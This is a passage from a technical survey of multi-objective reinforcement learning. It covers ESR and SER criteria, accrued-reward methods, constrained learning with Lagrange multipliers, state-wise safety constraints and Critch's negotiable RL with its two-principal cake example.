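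Kim and colleagues set the first step's reward to $u(\mathbf r_0)$ to remove the leftover constant, so the new rewards sum to exactly the utility of the whole run. The terms cancel only if the new rewards are added without discounting.

In Vamplew and Foale's example, the agent earns 0 on the first step, because the minimum of 4 and 0 is 0. On the second step, it earns 4 if it picks the complementary reward and 0 otherwise.

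For a small reward, $\tilde r_t$ is approximately a weighted sum of the entries of $\mathbf r_t$. The weights are the slopes of u at the accrued reward, so they change as rewards accrue. For a large reward, $\tilde r_t$ is still the exact change in utility, which avoids the errors of using the slopes to compare whole actions. When u is the sum of logarithms and the accrued reward is (9, 1), one more unit of the first objective adds log(10/9) ≈ 0.11 to the utility, and one more unit of the second adds log 2 ≈ 0.69.

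The agent still has to plan ahead. If the taxi's utility is the smaller of its two totals, the ride in A and the drive to B each add 0, and only the ride in B adds 1. An agent that looked only one step ahead would have no reason to leave A.

Because the result is an ordinary single-reward problem, existing algorithms work on it with little change. Kim and colleagues use this for offline learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded runs. They add the accrued reward and the time to each record, compute the new rewards and train as usual. As far as they know, nobody had optimised ESR offline before. In a simulated taxi task with two groups of passengers, the ESR policy served both groups in each run. In one recorded situation, after three trips for the first group, it switched to serving the second, while the SER policy kept serving the first.

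A test on a simulated four-legged robot is less convincing. The two objectives were movement in perpendicular directions, and utility grew exponentially with each, so committing to one direction per run gave more utility. An offline algorithm trained on the new rewards scored 1,251. Fixed weights that counted only the second direction scored 1,221, and equal weights scored 685. Someone who guessed the right direction could therefore have got nearly all of the gain over equal weights with fixed weights. Kim and colleagues' own method, designed to cover objectives that combine ESR with SER, scored only 1,067 when set to pure ESR.

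### Rounding the accrued reward

The extended Bellman equation needs a value for every possible accrued reward, and with discounting the number of possible accrued rewards may be vast. Peng, Tian and Fain's algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration, rounds each entry of the accrued reward down to a multiple of a step size α. It then fills in a table of values, working backwards from the end of the run.

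Rounding loses less than α per objective at each step, so the total loss over T steps and d objectives is less than dTα. Suppose that utility changes by less than ε whenever the entries of the return vector change by less than δ in total. Setting α = δ/(dT) then keeps the rounding error below δ, and Peng, Tian and Fain prove that the resulting policy's expected utility is within ε of the best possible.

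The guarantee requires a utility function that changes only slightly when the rewards change slightly. This excludes functions that add a bonus for reaching a threshold, because a tiny rounding error could remove the bonus. It also excludes the plain logarithm, which falls without limit near zero, so Peng, Tian and Fain use the sum of $\ln(x_i + 1)$ as their worked example.

If each step's rewards lie between 0 and 1, each objective has about T/α possible levels, and the table needs an entry for every combination of levels. The running time is therefore of the order

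$$|S|^2\,|A|\,(T/\alpha)^d = |S|^2\,|A|\,(dT^2/\delta)^d$$

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. This is much better than listing every history, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the run. But the number of objectives is in the exponent. For the logarithmic example with 100 steps and ε = 0.1, their bound calls for 400,000 levels per objective when there are two objectives, which makes 160 billion combinations. With three objectives it calls for 900,000 levels each, which makes more than 700 million billion.

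The experiments used a much coarser grid, with α = 1. In one experiment, a taxi had 100 steps on a 15-by-15 map to serve two to five queues of passengers. With two queues and the geometric mean as utility, the algorithm scored 7.6. The best alternative, which gave each queue's own best policy an equal share of the time, scored 6.4. Equal fixed weights scored 0, which is the geometric mean whenever the taxi ignores one queue completely. With five queues, the algorithm scored 2.3 and the next best method scored 1.2.

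When utility was the number of trips for the worse-off of two queues, however, the algorithm scored 3.0, below the time-sharing method's 4.1. A higher score was possible, because on what appears to be the same task the algorithm scored 5.28 with a smooth approximation to the minimum, the power mean with exponent −10. For two objectives this mean is at most 1.072 times the smaller one, so the worse-off queue must have received at least 4.9 trips. The theorem covers the minimum, so the low score probably comes from the coarse grid or the implementation.

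### Learning by trial and error

Filling in the table requires knowing how the environment works. Peng, Tian and Fain also give a version that first explores the environment to build its own model, but most work on ESR uses neural networks that learn from experience.

The first such algorithm was Expected Utility Policy Gradient (EUPG), introduced in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return* (Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2018). The paper uses the example of a cook who has to catch fish in a river and then gather wood in a forest. Grilling one fish takes two units of wood. With five steps left, a cook who has two fish should leave for the forest, since one step of walking and four of gathering could be just enough to grill both, while a cook who has none should stay at the river for another step or two.

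EUPG runs the current policy to the end, adds up the reward vectors and computes the utility of the total. It then adjusts the policy to reduce the loss

$$L = -\sum_t u(\mathbf R_t + \mathbf F_t)\,\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \mathbf R_t, t)$$

where $\mathbf F_t$ is the sum of the rewards from step t onwards. Actions become more likely in proportion to the utility of the run in which they occurred. After each adjustment the algorithm needs fresh runs, because the old ones came from a different policy.

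The accrued reward appears twice in this formula, inside the utility and as an input to the policy. Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé removed it from each place in turn and averaged the results over 16 repetitions. On the fishing task, policies that received the accrued reward as an input did much better. On a random problem with 100 states and four objectives, this input made little difference to the final result, but leaving the accrued reward out of the utility clearly hurt performance. EUPG also produced the ESR work schedule in Mertens and colleagues' simulation of toxic tasks.

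EUPG gives every action in a run the same credit, so a good choice in a run that went badly for other reasons counts as a bad one. The algorithm needs many runs to average this out. Actor-critic methods reduce the problem by training a second network, the critic, to predict how a run will turn out. The policy network, or actor, then learns from the difference between the critic's predictions before and after an action.

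An ordinary critic predicts the average future reward, which is not enough to calculate the expected utility here. Suppose utility is the smaller entry of the total reward vector, the accrued reward is (2, 2), and the next reward will be (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. The average total is (4, 4), which has a utility of 4, but every run ends at (6, 2) or (2, 6), with a utility of 2. Multi-Objective Categorical Actor-Critic (MOCAC), which Reymond and colleagues published in 2023, therefore uses a critic that predicts a probability for each point on a grid of future return vectors. The algorithm adds the accrued reward to each point, applies the utility function and averages the results, weighted by the predicted probabilities. This grid also grows exponentially with the number of objectives. With 11 levels per objective, it has 121 points for two objectives and 161,051 for five. *Deep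 Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Utility-Based Infrastructural Maintenance Optimization* (2024) combines this critic with an actor network built for problems with very many possible actions.

Peng, Pauwels and Baier (2025), in *Multi-Objective Utility Actor Critic with Utility Critic for Nonlinear Utility Function*, do without the grid. Their critic takes the state and the accrued reward and predicts one number, the expected utility of the whole run. They justify this with a version of the augmented problem in which every step pays nothing except the last, which pays $u(\mathbf R_T)$. The method, MOUAC, repeats four steps:

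1. Run the current policy to the end and record the accrued reward at each step and the final utility.
2. For each step, average the critic's predictions at all later points of the run, and subtract its prediction at the current point.
3. Make the action taken at that step more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative.
4. Move the critic's predictions for the visited points towards the utility that the run achieved.

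On a fishing task with 13 steps, a 25% chance of a catch and a 65% chance of finding wood, MOUAC reached a utility of about 1.4. MOCAC reached about 1.3 when Peng, Pauwels and Baier ran it, but Reymond and colleagues had reported 1.4. MOUAC matches the best earlier result and has fewer settings to tune.

The other main test has two parallel rails. Moving along one rail earns (1, 0), moving along the other earns (0, 1), and crossing between them carries a small penalty. With neural-network policies, MOUAC did best, while MOCAC did well at first but then stopped improving and finished behind EUPG. In a longer version of the task, using a policy with one adjustable parameter, EUPG and MOUAC both came close to the best possible utility, estimated by simulation at about 20.2. MOUAC needed fewer runs to do so.

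Chouaki and colleagues instead adapt deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and can reuse old experience. Their algorithm, MO-CDQN, predicts a grid of future return vectors for each action and shifts the grid by the reward already received. It then applies the utility function and favours the action with the highest average utility. In a variant, five learners with different utility functions share their experience. The table shows median utilities over five repetitions.

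| Task and utility function | EUPG | MOCAC | MO-CDQN | MO-CDQN with shared experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit Tree, smaller of two objectives | 3.07 | 2.04 | 4.11 | 4.81 |
| Fruit Tree, product of two objectives | 23.98 | 10.64 | 24.78 | 36.04 |
| Four-Room, product of three objectives | 0.61 | 0.57 | 10.12 | 24.64 |

The advantage in Four-Room is large, though results varied a good deal between repetitions. Fruit Tree is a weak test of memory because the agent walks down a branching tree and receives its reward only at the end, so it has no earlier reward to remember. The results in the last column also benefit from extra data, since each of the five sharing learners could learn from all 500,000 steps, whereas each separate learner had 100,000.

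The theorem that Chouaki and colleagues use to show that their method converges is wrong in general as stated, so the support for the method comes from their experiments. According to the theorem, each update multiplies the difference between two estimates of expected utility by at most γK, where K measures how steep the utility function is. With one state, one action, one objective and a utility equal to half the return, K is ½, but an update multiplies the difference by γ, which is larger than the theorem's bound of γ/2.

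### Rewards after deployment

Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent whose policy depends on accrued reward must keep receiving rewards after it has finished learning. Without them, its running total is no longer correct, and it can't follow the policy it has learned. An agent with a single reward signal needs rewards only during learning, so its designers can switch the signal off once the policy is final.

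In a video game or in online trading, the rewards remain available after training, and a taxi can count its own passengers. A robot's rewards are harder to obtain, because researchers often measure them with equipment that exists only in the laboratory, such as thermal cameras, motion-capture systems and accelerometers. An agent trained in a simulator may have received rewards based on internal variables of the simulator that no real-world sensor can measure. Even where the equipment is present, it may break down, leaving the robot unable to follow its policy although its own cameras still work.

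Vamplew and Foale suggest a reward model, a network that predicts the reward vector from the state, the action and the next state. The true rewards are available during training, so the network can learn from them directly. This should make it easier to train than the reward models used for language models, which have to infer a reward from people's preferences.

But a model of this kind predicts average rewards, and a second example shows the consequence. The agent can again take the gamble that gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) and then choose a complementary reward. It also has a safe route that always ends at (3, 3). If the agent can observe its rewards, the gamble is better, with a utility of 4 in every run compared with 3 for the safe route.

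Suppose the designers deploy this policy with a reward model in place of the true rewards. For the gamble, the model predicts (2, 2), the average of (4, 0) and (0, 4). The agent then reaches the second step with an accrued reward of (2, 2), which did not occur in training, so its behaviour there is unpredictable. Whatever it does, it will choose the wrong reward half the time and average 2. An agent without access to the true rewards does best by taking the safe route.

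Vamplew and Foale conclude that designers who expect to lose access to the rewards should use the model's rewards throughout training too. This works in their example, where the agent expects the gamble to end at (6, 2) or (2, 6), with a utility of 2, and takes the safe route.

A small change to the example makes the advice fail. Suppose the second step of the gamble also offers a reward of (2, 2). According to the model's rewards, the gamble can now end at (4, 4), with a utility of 4, so an agent trained on them takes it. The actual runs end at (6, 2) or (2, 6), so the agent gets a utility of 2, while the safe route would have given it 3. Training on the model's rewards replaces the average utility of the possible outcomes with the utility of their average. This matters less for SER, and Vamplew and Foale note that earlier work on SER already builds the augmented state from expected rewards.

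For ESR, it would be safer to score each training run with the true rewards but show the policy only the information it will have after deployment. EUPG could do this by applying the utility function to the true total and giving the policy the model's running total as input. In the modified example, the gamble would then score 2 during training, and the agent would learn to take the safe route. Vamplew and Foale suggest related future research that would treat the accrued reward as "privileged information" and adapt methods for agents that have more information in training than after deployment.

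## Weights that follow long-run averages and constraints

The SER criterion judges an agent by its average results, which can make sense when the agent repeats the same task many times. The weights that SER implies depend on averages over many runs, whereas under ESR they depend on the rewards already received in the current run.

### From single actions to visit frequencies

An ordinary learning algorithm evaluates an action by its reward and the value of the state it leads to. Under SER this is not enough because, as Kim and colleagues explain, an action's contribution depends on the policy's whole average return vector. In the example with outcomes (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) and the sum of logarithms as utility, moving a little probability from the first action to the third raises utility if the agent nearly always takes the first action. The same change lowers utility if the agent nearly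 always takes the third, so no fixed score for the third action is right in both cases.

The agent therefore has to choose all its action probabilities together. Let $d(s,a)$ be the expected number of times per run that a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The average return vector is a weighted sum of these visit frequencies, so the SER problem becomes

$$\max_{d \ge 0}\; u\Big(\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\mathbf r(s,a)\Big)$$

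subject to

$$\sum_a d(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\Pr(s' \mid s,a) \quad\text{for every state } s'$$

where $p_0$ gives the probability of starting in each state. The constraint is a matter of bookkeeping: the agent acts in a state as often as it starts there or arrives there. For runs of a fixed length, Kim and colleagues keep separate frequencies for each time step.

If u is concave, this is a concave function on a convex set, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. The policy follows from the frequencies:

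$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} d(s,a')}$$

In the three-action example, the frequencies at the second step are the probabilities of the three actions, and the solution is ½, 0 and ½. In larger problems, solving for the frequencies directly requires one variable for every state-action pair and full knowledge of how the environment works.

### Weights from the running average

The Frank–Wolfe method breaks the problem into a series of ordinary learning problems with fixed weights:

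1. Compute the slopes of u at the average return so far.
2. With these slopes as weights, find the policy that has the highest weighted sum of rewards.
3. Mix that policy's visit frequencies into the running average and go back to step 1.

*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) sets out the procedure in this form.

The running average matters because the slopes at the optimum, (5, 5), are equal and would always leave the outer actions tied. The next table shows the results when the agent starts with the first action and recomputes the slopes after every run.

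| Actions so far | Average return | Slopes | Score of first action | Score of middle action | Score of third action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (9, 1) | 0.11, 1 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| First, third | (5, 5) | 0.20, 0.20 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| First, third, first | (6.33, 3.67) | 0.16, 0.27 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

After (9, 1) the weights favour the third action, which brings the average to (5, 5). The first and third actions then tie, and whichever the agent takes, the weights favour the other one next. Each successive pair of runs therefore contains one of each. After 101 runs that began and ended with the first action, the average is about (5.04, 4.96). Over many runs the agent balances the objectives as a coin toss would, without having to choose at random, although each single run is still lopsided.

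For a concave u, the weights also give a bound on how far the current average is from the optimum. The possible gain in utility is at most the best available weighted score minus the weighted score of the current average. At (9, 1) this bound is 9.1 − 2 = 7.1, and the true gain is log 25 − log 9 ≈ 1.02. At (5, 5) the bound is zero, so no policy does better. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) uses this bound as its stopping rule for a warehouse problem. In an outer loop, a "regulator" sets the multipliers on the objectives, and a deep Q-network solves each resulting weighted problem.

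To turn the mixture into a single policy, one has to average the frequencies, not the action probabilities. Suppose one policy reaches a junction in nine runs out of ten and turns left there, while another reaches it in one run out of ten and turns right. An equal mixture of the two turns left in 90% of its visits to the junction, whereas averaging the action probabilities would give 50%.

The method also needs a smooth utility function. The smaller of two returns, for example, is not smooth because it has a kink where the returns are equal. *Active Coverage for PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2023) mentions that Wagenmaker and Jamieson replace such functions with smooth approximations. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* cites a theorem about a "fully corrective" version of the method, which re-optimises the mixture of all the policies found so far. If the utility function is smooth and curved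 enough in every direction, this version shrinks the remaining shortfall by at least a constant factor at each step. In the three-action example, it finishes as soon as it has found both outer actions.

### How often Q-learning misses the best average

Many multi-objective algorithms extend Q-learning by storing a vector of values for each action and applying the utility function to those vectors in each state, rather than working with visit frequencies. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this approach finds the SER-optimal policy when the environment is random.

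In the Space Traders task, a ship carries a shipment from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. It chooses one of three routes for each leg.

| Route | Success, outward leg | Mean time, outward leg | Success, return leg | Mean time, return leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 100% | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 90% | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 85% | 0 |

The agent should complete at least 88% of its missions on average and, subject to that, take as little time as possible. Of the nine deterministic policies, the best is to go out by the direct route and return by the indirect one, which succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 time units on average. Going out by the indirect route and returning by the direct one has the same success rate but takes 19.9 time units.

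Ding and colleagues trained the standard algorithm 20 times, for 20,000 missions each. In one run it settled on the best policy, in 13 it went out indirectly and returned directly, in four it took the indirect route both ways, and in two it settled on a policy that succeeds only 85% of the time. They then gradually reduced the learning rate to zero, which removes most of the noise from the value estimates. With this change, all 20 runs ended with the same policy, but it was the one that takes 19.9.

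The agent makes its mistake at planet B. It gets its reward for success only at the end of the mission, so at B it has received none, whichever route it took there. The direct route back succeeds 90% of the time, above the 88% threshold, and is faster than the indirect route, so the agent takes it. With that choice fixed, only the indirect route out keeps overall success above 88%. The correct choice at B depends on how many missions fail before reaching it. If the ship goes out by the direct route, a tenth of missions fail on the way, and a direct return would lower overall success to 81%.

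Ding and colleagues tried to repair this in several ways. One was to change the rewards, so that a lost ship costs −1 on the success objective. The agent then arrives at B by the direct route with an expected reward of −0.1, which reflects the losses on the way. Another repair was a new algorithm, MOSS, which estimates how often the agent reaches each state and what happens when it does not. It values an action a in state s at

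$$U(a) = p(s)\,\big[\mathbf P(s) + \mathbf Q(s,a)\big] + \big(1-p(s)\big)\,\mathbf E_{\neg s}$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability of reaching the state, $\mathbf P(s)$ the average reward accrued by then, $\mathbf Q(s,a)$ the expected future reward and $\mathbf E_{\neg s}$ the average return of runs that miss the state. For a direct return after a direct outward leg, the success entry is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81, so the agent correctly rejects it. A third approach, policy options, made the agent choose one of the nine complete policies before setting off.

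They also altered the task, either by adding a state that delays the loss of the ship or by swapping the time penalties of the two legs, which makes taking the indirect route out and the direct route back the best policy. The table shows how many of 20 runs ended on the best policy.

| Method | Task | Decaying learning rate | Constant learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | Original | 0 | 1 |
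| Penalty for a lost ship | Original | 20 | 10 |
| Penalty for a lost ship | Extra state | 0 | 0 |
| MOSS | Original | 20 | 15 |
| MOSS | Swapped time costs | 0 | 0 |
| Policy options | Original | 20 | 14 |
| Policy options | Extra state | 20 | 10 |
| Policy options | Swapped time costs | 19 | 13 |

MOSS fails on the swapped task because its statistics include the agent's exploratory actions. Even if the best policy always reaches B, the agent sometimes tries a risky route on the way, so the estimated probability of reaching B is below 1 and a direct return appears to miss the threshold. Policy options work because they remove the decision at B, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, and three actions and ten states already give 59,049.

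The right-hand column shows the effect of noise. When the learning rate is constant, a policy that succeeds 81% of the time can have a lucky streak that pushes its estimate above the threshold, and the agent then ranks it best.

All of this concerns one very small task and a utility function with a sharp threshold, which is unusually sensitive to errors. Ding and colleagues also consider only deterministic policies, because some applications may not accept random ones. Where randomness is acceptable, there is a better policy than the one labelled "best". For example, the ship could always return by the indirect route, and go out by teleport 80% of the time and by the indirect route otherwise. It would then succeed in exactly 88% of missions and take 11.2 units on average instead of 14.5.

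### Multipliers that rise while a constraint is violated

The 88% requirement is a constraint, and a Lagrange multiplier turns it into a weight. Let λ be the number of time units the agent would give up for one unit of success, so that each policy scores λ times its success rate minus its mean time. At λ = 90, teleporting out and returning indirectly scores 76.5 − 8.5 = 68, and taking the indirect route both ways also scores 90 − 22 = 68. The best deterministic policy that meets the requirement scores 66.5, and no value of λ gives it the highest score. Just below λ = 90, the agent teleports out and misses the requirement. Above 90, it always takes the indirect route both ways.

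If λ rises when success is below 88% and falls when success is above it, λ will settle into small movements around 90, and the agent will switch between the two policies. Teleporting falls short of the requirement by 3 percentage points and the indirect route exceeds it by 12, so the two balance when the agent takes the indirect route in one run out of five, which is the best random policy.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, develop this idea for tasks that go on indefinitely. The agent maximises the long-run average of a main reward $r_0$ while the average of each other reward $r_i$ must be at least $c_i$. It acts on the weighted reward

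$$r_\lambda = r_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(r_i - c_i)$$

for an epoch of $T_0$ steps, and then updates each multiplier:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; \lambda_i - \frac{\eta}{T_0}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{epoch}} \big(r_i(s_t,a_t) - c_i\big)\Big)$$

Here η is the step size. A shortfall raises the weight on that reward, and a surplus lowers it.

Their main example is an agent that monitors two regions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and has a base, $R_0$. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at base. One optimal policy is to choose between the two available moves with a fair coin at every step, so that the agent spends a third of its time in each place.

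With fixed weights, the agent's reward per step is, apart from a constant, 1 at base, $\lambda_1$ in $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ in $R_2$. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to base every other step, which is as often as it can, so it spends only half its time in the two regions instead of two-thirds. If $\lambda_1$ is above 1 and above $\lambda_2$, it stays in $R_1$ for ever. If both are 1, the reward is the same everywhere and every policy is optimal. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that no weighted sum of the rewards produces the desired policy. This is consistent with the theorem of Lu and colleagues that each Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some fixed weights, because the desired policy is optimal for the weights (1, 1), though so is every other policy.

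The same difficulty affects algorithms that adjust the multipliers during training and then keep the final policy. The multipliers fluctuate around 1, and the policy at any moment either leaves $R_1$ immediately or never leaves it. Neither policy is close to optimal, so the final policy is not either, no matter when training stops.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep updating the multipliers after training. During training, the agent receives the multipliers as part of its state and learns how to act for each of their values, which is an ordinary learning problem. Once deployed, the agent updates the multipliers after every epoch and follows the policy for their current values. They prove that, with probability 1, the long-run averages then meet every requirement, and that the average main reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where B bounds the size of $r_i - c_i$.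 The proof assumes that some policy exceeds all the requirements by a margin, and that each epoch's rewards give an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run average.

The monitoring example used ten-step epochs and a step size of 0.5. $\lambda_1$ rose by about 0.17 after an epoch with no time in $R_1$ and fell by about 0.33 after an epoch spent entirely there. The agent's probability of staying in $R_1$ jumped between 0 and 1, but its share of time there averaged a third over 1,000 epochs. In a larger test, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

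They also tried a primal-dual method, which improves the policy gradually while the multipliers move. There $\lambda_1$ passed 1 after about 382,000 epochs, and the policy switched some 8,000 epochs later, because the agent had to relearn what to do. An agent that has already learned a response to every multiplier can switch at once. (The multiplier's step size in the primal-dual run was also 200 times smaller, so the two delays are not directly comparable.)

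The multipliers act as a memory, since $\lambda_i$ is proportional to the total shortfall so far unless the update hits its floor of zero. The accrued reward similarly records what an ESR agent has already received. The floor limits how much the agent can offset later shortfalls by exceeding a requirement earlier. The multipliers share a drawback that Vamplew and Foale identified for accrued rewards, which is that the agent must keep receiving its rewards after deployment.

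Calvo-Fullana and colleagues mention the alternative of averaging the policies that the agent has used and drawing actions from the result. This reproduces the long-run averages if the agent draws a complete policy and follows it for a long stretch, but it may not if the action probabilities are averaged in each state. For example, an agent that spends half its time alternating between base and $R_1$ and the other half staying in $R_1$ is at base a quarter of the time. Averaging the action probabilities makes it leave $R_1$ with probability one half at each step, so it is at base a third of the time.

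### A separate multiplier for each state

A constraint on an average permits bad moments as long as good ones make up for them. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that a self-driving car has to keep a safe distance at every moment, because a collision takes only one step. They impose the constraint on each state separately, so the multiplier becomes a function λ(s). No policy can satisfy the constraint in some states, such as when the car is moving fast just in front of an obstacle. The multiplier would grow without limit in those states, so they cap it.

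With continuous states, a neural network has to produce the multipliers, and training tends to oscillate. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the oscillation to delay. The multiplier is still low when the policy becomes dangerous, and by the time it has risen, the policy may already be safe, so the higher penalty makes it too cautious. A network makes this worse because raising the multiplier at a hazard also raises it at safe states nearby. As the policy changes, training on newly visited states can also erase the penalty at hazards that the agent has stopped visiting.

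Their method, ALaM, adds a penalty proportional to the square of the violation, which affects the policy immediately while the multiplier catches up. It also changes how the network learns. For each state they compute a target

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s) = \max\big(0,\; \lambda(s) + \rho\,F(s)\big)$$

where F(s) measures the future violation from that state and ρ is the strength of the penalty, and they train the network to match it. With λ = 0.5 and ρ = 2, a violation of 0.3 gives a target of 1.1, and a safety margin of 0.4 gives a target of 0. In the experiments F is the expected discounted number of future violations, which is never negative, so with a limit of zero the target could never fall. Zhang and colleagues use a limit of 0.1 instead, to avoid overcautious policies.

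ALaM was compared with seven other algorithms on eight simulated robot tasks, with five random seeds and four million steps each. It had the best overall balance of return and safety, and its training curves were much steadier than those of an earlier multiplier network. A version that kept the squared penalty but updated the network in the usual way, instead of training it to match a target, oscillated more. At higher speeds, the learned multipliers were higher around an obstacle, where the robot needs more room to brake, and lower inside the obstacle, because a fast robot leaves sooner.

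The case for ALaM depends on the experiments because the convergence proof is less informative. The proof assumes that the network can represent the multipliers exactly, that return is concave in the policy, and that violations are convex in it. Describing the policy by its visit frequencies usually provides this concavity and convexity, but Zhang and colleagues say that this approach is hard to extend to infinitely many constraints.

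After training, ALaM's policy no longer needs the multipliers, whereas the monitoring agent must keep updating its own. ALaM's constraints also differ in that a state's safety does not depend on how much time the agent has spent elsewhere, so ALaM's agent does not have to track a shortfall.

### Combining averages with single runs

Someone may care about both individual runs and the average. Kim and colleagues cover both with the objective

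$$J(\pi) = G\big(\mathbb E_\pi[F(\mathbf R)]\big)$$

where $\mathbf R$ is the return vector of a run. The function F turns it into one or more utilities, $f_1, \dots, f_n$, and G combines their averages. If F leaves the returns unchanged and G is concave, this is SER. If G is a weighted sum, it is ESR.

One family of such objectives moves gradually from ESR at α = 0 to SER at α = 1. For α between 0 and 1, F replaces each return x by $(x^\alpha - 1)/\alpha$, and G adds up $(y^{1-\alpha} - 1)/(1-\alpha)$ over the resulting averages y. In the three-action example, the middle action is better when α is below ½, and the coin toss between the outer actions is better when α is above ½. They are equally good at α = ½, where F depends on the square root of each return. The middle action gives a root of 2 on both objectives, and the coin toss gives an average root of (3 + 1)/2 = 2.

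When both functions are nonlinear, the weight on a small amount of objective i is a product of slopes, summed over the utilities:

$$w_i(\mathbf R) = \sum_j \mu_j\,\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}(\mathbf R), \qquad \mu_j = \frac{\partial G}{\partial y_j}\big(\mathbb E_\pi[F]\big)$$

The slopes of F depend on the reward accrued in the current run, and the slopes of G depend on averages over all runs.

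AETDICE, their algorithm, learns such a policy from recorded runs. It prepares the records as for ESR, except that the new reward is a vector, $\tilde{\mathbf r}_t$, with the change in each $f_j$. It then trains a value function ν together with the weights μ and computes for each recorded action

$$e_t = \boldsymbol\mu \cdot \tilde{\mathbf r}_t + \nu(\tilde s_{t+1}) - \nu(\tilde s_t), \qquad \omega_t = \max\big(0,\; 1 + e_t/\beta\big)$$

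where $\tilde s_t$ is the augmented state. Finally, the policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, each in proportion to $\omega_t$. The weights are Lagrange multipliers, and training moves them to the slopes of G at the estimated averages.

At the SER optimum of the three-action example, those slopes are equal, so the outer actions should tie. β resolves the tie by penalising policies for departing from the recorded behaviour, which singles out one of the tied mixtures. If the data contain the three actions equally often, any β up to 4/15 produces exactly the fair coin toss.

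The method needs data that cover both the states and the accrued rewards the agent may have when it reaches them, and this coverage becomes harder to get as objectives are added. The recorded runs also come from policies with many different trade-offs, so β has to be very small to let the agent depart from most of them. In the maze tests, Kim and colleagues tried β values from 10⁻⁶ down to 10⁻¹⁰.

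In the taxi task, the SER policy served only one group of passengers in each run, and which group it served varied between runs. The SER and ESR policies each did best by their own criterion. On a logarithmic scale, the SER policy scored 1.80 under SER and 0.11 under ESR, while the ESR policy scored 1.13 under SER and 1.20 under ESR. A method designed only for ESR can still do better than AETDICE under ESR. In a maze with three goals, one such method scored 7.20 and AETDICE scored 6.79.

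The experiment with the four-legged robot is the clearest test of the combined objective. F is the same exponential utility as before, which favours one direction per run, and G is the sum of logarithms, which rewards balance across runs. The table shows averages over five random seeds.

| Method | Average utility, first direction | Average utility, second direction | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
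| Equal fixed weights | 585 | 794 | 13.05 |
| Earlier SER method | 617 | 748 | 13.04 |
| ESR, first direction only | 1,296 | 327 | 12.96 |
| ESR, equal weights | 86 | 2,401 | 12.23 |
| AETDICE | 817 | 1,083 | 13.69 |

AETDICE went one way in 67% of runs and the other way in 33%, and it beat equal fixed weights in both directions. Kim and colleagues remark that such a balance is difficult to achieve with a linear G because the weights would need precise tuning. But tossing a coin before each run to choose between the two ESR policies in the table would, by the same figures, give average utilities of 691 and 1,364 and a combined score of 13.76, slightly above AETDICE's. On a two-legged robot, AETDICE's lead was well within the variation between seeds with expert data (13.87 against 13.78) but clearer with data from weaker policies (14.37 against 14.01).

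The two-legged robot also shows that a concave G can act as a constraint. Kim and colleagues first rewarded the robot for distance relative to energy use. When they put most of the emphasis on energy, it often collapsed, because a fall ends the run and stops the energy count. They then added the logarithm of its average posture score minus a minimum, and the collapses stopped. The weight on posture is the slope of that logarithm, which grows without limit as the average falls toward the minimum. This weight therefore rises before the agent violates the constraint, whereas a Lagrange multiplier starts to rise only after a violation.

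## Weights that follow whose predictions come true

Harsanyi's theorem gives fixed weights only if everyone has the same beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two principals who build an agent together but disagree about what it will encounter. They might be a couple with a household robot or two nations with a powerful AI system. Critch proves that a policy is Pareto-optimal by the principals' initial beliefs only if the agent multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal assigned to the agent's observations. The principal who predicts better therefore gains influence over the agent's goals. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove the same theorem, and Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, add a small experiment.

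### Two people and a cake

All three papers use the same example. A robot can give a whole cake to Alice, give it to Bob, or cut it in half for them to share. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from a whole one. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each knows what the other believes.

Suppose the robot gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and Bob expects the same. Cutting the cake would give each of them 20, so both prefer to bet on the colour.

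No fixed weights lead to this policy. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, cutting it scores 20 and giving Bob the whole cake scores 30(1 − r), whatever the colour. The robot therefore gives it all to Bob if r is below 1/3, cuts it if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives it all to Alice if r is above 2/3. At exactly 1/3, cutting ties with giving Bob everything, so the robot could choose between them by colour. But Alice would still never get more than half, so her expected utility could not exceed 20. The same is true of Bob at 2/3.

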